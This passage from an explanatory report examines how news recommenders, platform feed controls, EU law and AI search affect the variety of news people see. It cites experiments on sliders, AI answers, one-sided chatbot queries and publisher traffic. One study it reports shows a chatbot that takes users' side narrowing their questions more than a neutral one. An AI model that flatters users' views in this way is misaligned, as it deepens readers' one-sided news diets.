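To measure how extreme each person's top 200 articles were, the researchers averaged the articles' slant ratings, ignoring the sign. A score of 0 means the list was entirely neutral, and 2 means it came entirely from the extremes. They sorted participants into three groups by how extreme their lists were at the start. The table shows the change over the session. The last two figures in the "votes only" column are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

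| Extremeness at the start | With sliders | Votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Low | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Medium | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| High | −0.40 | −0.01 |

People whose lists started out moderately or highly extreme used the sliders to move towards the centre, while those who could only vote hardly moved. People who started near the centre used the sliders to move slightly away from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that many readers may have a "sweet spot" and prefer news that leans somewhat their way without being extreme. If so, a designer who believes in user control has to accept that sliders will make some people's news more partisan.

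The evidence for these differences is moderate. The differences between the slider and voting groups are statistically significant by the usual standard in the low, medium and high rows, but not for everyone together. None of them passes the stricter threshold the researchers give for multiple comparisons, and each row after the first is based on only about 34 people.

The political variety of the lists, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 in the slider group. The paper's abstract describes this as a trade-off of moving to the centre, but variety also fell by 0.16 in the group without sliders, so the sliders neither caused the narrowing nor prevented it.

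A list can become more moderate and less varied at once. If half of Dana's articles are very liberal and half very conservative, her list has an extremeness of 2 and an entropy of 0.43. If she replaces them all with neutral articles, both fall to 0. The sliders made this outcome likely because they set only the average slant. Someone who moved the tax slider to the middle could get centrist articles when they wanted arguments from both sides. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that readers had no way to ask for a mixture on one topic, and worry that adding that option would make the page overwhelming.

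People who had the sliders also agreed much more strongly that they had learned how news recommenders work. But both groups believed they had seen diverse political views, and people in the voting group changed their minds only when the researchers showed them a chart of the slant of the articles they had read. A simple chart may therefore reveal a narrow diet better than controls do. The slider group also enjoyed the recommendations less, perhaps because adjusting the sliders took effort.

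### The controls platforms offer

Several platforms now let users edit the interests an algorithm has inferred. Facebook's version lists topics users can add or remove. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Meta, Facebook's owner, added a chatbot to this tool on 13 October 2026. Users can type what they want to see in their main feed and in Reels, Facebook's short videos. When they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask them why.

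Instagram has similar topic controls, and Threads, another Meta platform, launched "Your Algo" on 16 June 2026, according to WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate*. TikTok lets people adjust topics and filter out keywords.

These controls are weaker than they look. Meta combines a user's instructions with the signals it already collects, and gives a newly added interest extra weight only for a limited period, according to Hutchinson's *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (2026). TikTok's topic settings don't remove a subject entirely. A user who asks for less football and then watches one goal can't be sure whether the algorithm will give more weight to the request or the viewing. Trattner proposes that a request to pause or remove a topic should last for a stated time unless the user changes it, and that platforms should explain what will replace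 the topic.

Topic controls also don't set the mix of viewpoints. Dana could add "minimum wage" to her interests and get 20 posts in favour of the rise. She could type a request for the best arguments against it, but she would do so only if she already wanted to read them.

More ambitious tools let people write their own ranking. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of custom feeds are publicly available, some with tens of thousands of users. In Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan's *PILOT* (2025), ten people compared three sets of controls for building a feed on the social network Bluesky. Their experience depended less on the number of controls than on whether they could check what a change did and fix it.

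### How many people use them?

People like the idea of control over what they see. In a 2024 YouGov poll of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling users by default and show content that users choose, while 9% were opposed (People v. Big Tech, *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender*). People v. Big Tech, which campaigns against such profiling, commissioned the poll, and few people would object to choosing their own content when the question is worded that way.

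There is little public evidence on how many people use feed controls. In August 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was still seeking contractors to help it find out, according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026). Evidence on other optional tools is discouraging. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an opt-in feature reminding them to take a break, according to internal documents cited in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026). People may be keener to choose their topics than to limit their time. But even if a tenth of users opened the feed settings, the platform's default would still determine what everyone else saw.

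Even when users can control how varied their reading is, the designer still has to choose the default, and the people with the narrowest diets may be the least likely to change it.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU (European Commission, 2025), to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Article 25 bans deceptive design that distorts users' choices.

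None of these articles requires a varied feed. A platform can comply by showing everyone the most popular posts, or by showing them posts from the accounts they follow in chronological order. On Facebook, a chronological feed gave people slightly less content from the opposing side. The profiled feed can remain the default. Trattner adds that platforms don't have to offer a full reset, although the Commission's voluntary guidelines on protecting children recommend one. The largest platforms must also assess risks to media pluralism, but the law sets no target for pluralism.

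The right to avoid profiling can conflict with widening people's reading. A recommender that isn't allowed to use Dana's history can't identify which arguments are new to her. It could still show everyone the same broad selection, as a newspaper does, but it couldn't use methods that start from what a reader has already read.

Disclosure has limits too. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains that several machine-learning models work together to choose posts, and that the models and their inputs change frequently. A user who reads this explanation will understand the system better but still won't know how much it narrows her own feed.

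### Enforcement so far

The first court ruling on these duties came from a lawsuit by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom rather than by a regulator. The group sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a national election. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but users had trouble finding them, and both apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section.

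On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that this broke Articles 27 and 38. It held that repeatedly making people choose causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, and that the freedom to choose a recommender is fundamental to gathering information in a democracy. The court objected to the platform's steering on grounds of autonomy, as critics of diversity-seeking recommenders do when they object to steering by those systems. It ordered Meta to remember Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to find.

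According to Fabbri, Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the election, and about 4% of users still didn't have them in mid-March. An appeal court upheld the ruling that month and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order doesn't cover users in other EU countries.

EDRi, a Brussels-based association of digital rights groups, joined a complaint to the Irish regulator about Facebook and Instagram (EDRi, 2025) and later accused YouTube of making its non-profiling option counter-intuitive and hard to reach (EDRi, 2026). The DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* finds the same faults on most of the largest platforms. It recommends that the Commission go further and promote a choice of recommenders run by other companies, which would at least stop one firm from defining the spectrum for everyone.

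The independent audits that the law requires haven't filled the gap. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that the reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions, and that they left out how people experience the controls. An auditor can confirm that a control exists without learning whether people can find it or notice a difference after using it.

By July 2026 the Commission had not officially interpreted what an easily accessible choice means. Its own cases have concentrated on other harms. That month it preliminarily found that Meta hadn't properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), from 3 December, concerns scam advertisements. If the Commission confirms that finding, it can fine Meta up to 6%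 of its worldwide annual turnover.

The EU came closer to regulating narrow feeds in November 2026, when it told TikTok to change its For You feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). But a platform can break up a run of similar videos without adding political variety. For example, TikTok could put cookery videos between Dana's football clips and still never show her an argument against the minimum wage rise.

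## Do AI search and chatbots widen or narrow the news people get?

AI search can show people more topics while drawing on fewer sources. In a large experiment at the Washington Post, AI answers gave readers information on more topics and left them with more in common. But audits have found that AI systems use fewer outlets than ordinary news search does, and people seem to ask chatbots more one-sided questions than they type into a search box. AI answers also reduce visits to the websites they draw on, which could eventually leave people with less news to choose from.

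### From a list to a single answer

A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the reader chooses among them. An AI search system also retrieves pages, but a language model then writes one answer from them, usually with links to a few of the sources. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Suppose Dana asks how the proposed minimum wage rise would affect jobs. A conventional search gives her ten links, and she may notice headlines from both a restaurant trade magazine and a union, even if she opens only one. An AI system might retrieve the same ten pages, write 150 words based on six of them and cite four. The model then does much of the selection as it writes. It may leave out a study or reduce it to half a sentence, and Dana can't tell unless she opens the sources. Re-ranking the retrieved pages would change the model's source material, but not how it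 summarises that material.

In the UK, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election, according to the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Other people get AI answers without asking for them, because Google now puts "AI Overviews" above many search results. For *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), Aral, Li and Zuo ran the same 12,000 searches in 2024 and 2025. The number of countries where Google showed these overviews rose from 7 to 229, and the share of US searches that produced one rose from 42% to 67%.

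### More topics at the Washington Post

The Washington Post tested AI answers on its site from 1 October to 7 November 2024, before launching them publicly. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers. The newspaper had assigned each reader to one of two groups when they first searched the site. The 26,639 readers in the control group got the usual ranked results. The other 10,922 also got an AI answer that cited up to five articles, shown above the results. Both groups searched the same archive.

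The researchers used software to estimate what share of each article was about each of 58 topics. They counted each AI answer as an additional article and gave it the average topic mix of the articles it cited. "Shared information" meant information on the 14 topics that reached the most readers in the control group. An article that was 60% about those topics added 0.6 to a reader's total for shared information.

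| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Information on other topics per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Readers reached by shared topics | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Readers reached, counting only opened articles | 36.9% | 35.1% |

The total amount of information per reader rose by 82%. Shared information rose by 69% and information on the other topics rose by 95%, so people had more information in common, even though the shared topics fell from 50% to 46% of what they got.

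Most of the gain depends on counting every answer shown on screen as information consumed, though the records don't show whether anyone read the answers. The control group's search results weren't counted this way, although people can learn something from skimming headlines. An answer is also likely to look broader than a single article because its topic mix is an average of several articles. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' topics were not significantly more varied, and the shared topics reached slightly fewer people. The opened articles did shift towards less popular topics.

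Readers assigned to AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened about 6% more articles overall. The share of new readers the newspaper assigned to AI answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search, but adjusting for this gave similar results.

The experiment's bigger limitation is that it measured topics, not viewpoints, so answers that all leaned the same way politically could still count as varied. The articles also came from a single newspaper, so the experiment can't show whether AI answers lead people to more outlets or fewer. Lee and colleagues warn that summaries may leave out qualifications or obscure disagreement.

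### One-sided questions

Chatbots may also change what people ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research universal health care, student debt relief or federal funding for "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Participants then wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and others a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each issue, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents, which were split fairly evenly between the two sides.

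For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of questions that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that favoured it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the basic chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. Since people asked only three or four questions each, the chatbot differences amount to about one extra one-sided question for every two people. Chatbot users also wrote longer and more opinionated questions, perhaps because using a chatbot feels like talking to someone.

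The extra one-sidedness didn't measurably change people's attitudes, and their essays were equally one-sided in all three groups. But when the researchers then showed everyone one new article on each side, chatbot users more strongly favoured the one they agreed with. Their agreement ratings for the two articles differed by 1.8 or 1.9 points, compared with 0.8 among people who had used the search engine.

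Comparing only people's questions probably exaggerates the difference between the systems, because search engine users can also narrow their reading by choosing what to click. In this experiment, they opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users couldn't select in quite that way, but they spent longer on answers that agreed with them.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave some people a chatbot that took their side and others one that took the opposite side. The difference in questions was 43 points with the agreeing chatbot, compared with 16 for a neutral one. With the opposing chatbot it was 12 points, hardly lower than with the neutral one. The opposing chatbot did seem to make people's essays more balanced, though the evidence is borderline. A chatbot that agrees with its users could therefore narrow their questions more than one that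 disagrees would widen them.

### Similar sources

Even a balanced question may produce an AI answer based on similar sources. For *When Content is Goliath and Algorithm is David*, Ma, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 websites from Google's AI Overviews and its conventional results. The pages cited in the overviews were more similar in meaning to one another than the top conventional results were. Gemini, Google's language model, showed the same tendency when the researchers gave it documents directly, so the tendency probably comes from the model rather than from a special rule in Google's search engine. The researchers suggest that a model favours similar sources because it has to combine them into one coherent text.

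The model also favoured pages whose wording it could easily predict. When the researchers first used AI to polish the source pages, the summaries cited more sites and contained more varied information. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from writing style.

In *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT's answers with Google's results for questions that a search engine could plausibly answer. They represented each text as a vector and measured how far the most unusual text lay from the average. The distance was 1.027 for ChatGPT and 1.052 for Google, a difference of about 2%. The comparison leaves out most of what people use ChatGPT for, because 79% of what they typed into it, such as requests to write fiction, was unsuitable for a search engine. Neither this study nor the one on AI Overviews dealt specifically with news.

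### Audits of AI news search

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, every day for a week in May 2025. Google News returned 1,677 results from 291 websites. GPT-4o mini returned almost as many results, 1,657, but from only 127 websites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash used 157 and 117 websites, though they also returned fewer results. Claude spread its results across those websites about as evenly as Google News did. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures may not describe current products.

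The audits disagree about political slant. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cited more right-leaning and centrist sources, and fewer left-leaning ones, than conventional search. But *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) found that citations from 12 models consistently leaned left. Both findings could be right, because Yang measured slant against a neutral point, while Aral and colleagues measured it against conventional search, which earlier audits had found to lean left. The two studies also used different ratings of outlets.

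Yang's data came from real users, who compared two AI answers to the same question and chose the one they preferred. The slant of the news sources made no detectable difference to their choices. This suggests a company could balance its news sources without making its answers less popular. However, only 9% of citations went to news outlets, so balancing those would leave most of the sources unchanged.

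AI search can also cite news sources that are balanced on average but leave out a major outlet. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined an AI service in Iceland. On a scale from nationalist to internationalist, the news sources its web search cited matched the Icelandic public on average. Yet none of its 287 web-search answers cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

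*The News with ChatGPT* compared a news search tool based on GPT-4o with Google News, using more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries. Among the 592,008 articles retrieved, the tool's were less relevant and more controversial than those from Google News, though slightly less partisan. According to Yang, the tool combined GPT-4o with a separate news database, so some of its faults may have come from the database.

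The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 921 people in the United States and India. People who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they used it as a chatbot. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, a later version of the study, reports that participants who weren't men gained more knowledge but also had larger falls in accuracy. This combination is worrying for anyone hoping to widen people's reading, because a person who feels well informed after one answer has less reason to look for another account.

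### Drawing climate sceptics to science reporting

Designers can also use AI to make articles more appealing to people who would normally avoid them. The POPROX newsletter rewrote headlines to fit readers' interests. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, rewrote headlines to avoid contradicting readers' beliefs. They used Meta's Llama 3 model to write headlines that were true to a climate article but acceptable to someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. One headline about climate change making aircraft turbulence worse became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies".

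The model's output needed a lot of human checking. Of its 58 rewritten headlines, the researchers discarded 11 that had failed to make a separate group of sceptics expect a more agreeable article and another 19 that a professional fact-checker didn't rate highly enough for accuracy, which left 28.

About 2,000 Americans then used a mock social media site with 20 science headlines, 11 of them about climate change. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the rewritten climate headlines, and the rest saw the originals. Participants voted each headline up or down, bookmarked ten articles, and read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. The participants included 469 sceptics, who thought climate change was mainly natural or wasn't happening.

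Rewriting climate headlines raised the share that sceptics upvoted by 11 percentage points and the share they bookmarked by 7 points, though the increase in bookmarks wasn't statistically significant among sceptics alone. It had no detectable effect on people who already accepted that humans are the main cause of climate change. The upvotes are hard to interpret, because a sceptic who likes a headline about birds may not want to read about climate change.

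After reading an article, participants on average moved 0.8 to 2.7 points towards the scientific consensus on three 100-point scales. The shift was about the same whether they had seen original or rewritten headlines. Rewriting headlines could therefore change beliefs mainly by getting more sceptics to open an article. The experiment didn't test this, because everyone had to read one. Participants may also have moved partly to please the researchers, who showed them their earlier answers and invited changes.

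There was some evidence that sceptics were more likely to regret bookmarking an article if its headline had been rewritten, possibly because the article was more alarming than they expected. Bago and colleagues acknowledge that readers may see the method as manipulative, and that identifying sceptics could involve sensitive data. They suggest that publishers could circulate several versions of a headline without identifying sceptics. That would protect readers' privacy, but some would still open an article expecting something else. A publisher could reduce this by mentioning climate change just below the headline, though some sceptics would then probably skip the article.

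### Fewer visits to publishers

AI answers could also affect how much news there is to find. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed Google's AI Overviews for one group and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group used Google as usual.

Overviews appeared, or would have appeared without the extension, in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overviews clicked through to other websites an average of 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 average for people who didn't. The share of searches that led to no such click rose from 54% to 72%. Across all searches, including those with no overview, the average fell from 0.64 clicks to 0.52, or about 19%.

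The overviews didn't lead people to search more, so nothing made up for the lost clicks. At the Washington Post, people opened fewer articles per search but searched so much more that they opened more articles overall, and these searches took place on the newspaper's own site. A publisher may therefore gain from offering AI answers itself and still lose visits when Google offers them.

People didn't seem to get much in return for these lost visits. Those with and without the overviews were equally satisfied with Google and found it equally easy to get information. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. These people clicked through to other websites only 0.36 times per search and were less satisfied. But many dropped out or found ways around the change, so this comparison is less reliable.

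The experiment covered all kinds of websites, so news publishers may have lost a larger or smaller share of their visits than websites overall did. It also didn't measure whether publishers cut their reporting, but the concern is reasonable because many depend on visits to sell advertising and subscriptions. Small outlets may be especially vulnerable, since Aral and colleagues found that AI search links to less popular websites less often than conventional search does.

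British regulators have suggested letting publishers keep their work out of AI summaries. This might protect traffic to their sites, but it would leave the summaries with fewer sources. If the main outlets on only one side of the minimum wage debate opted out, Dana would get a more one-sided answer.
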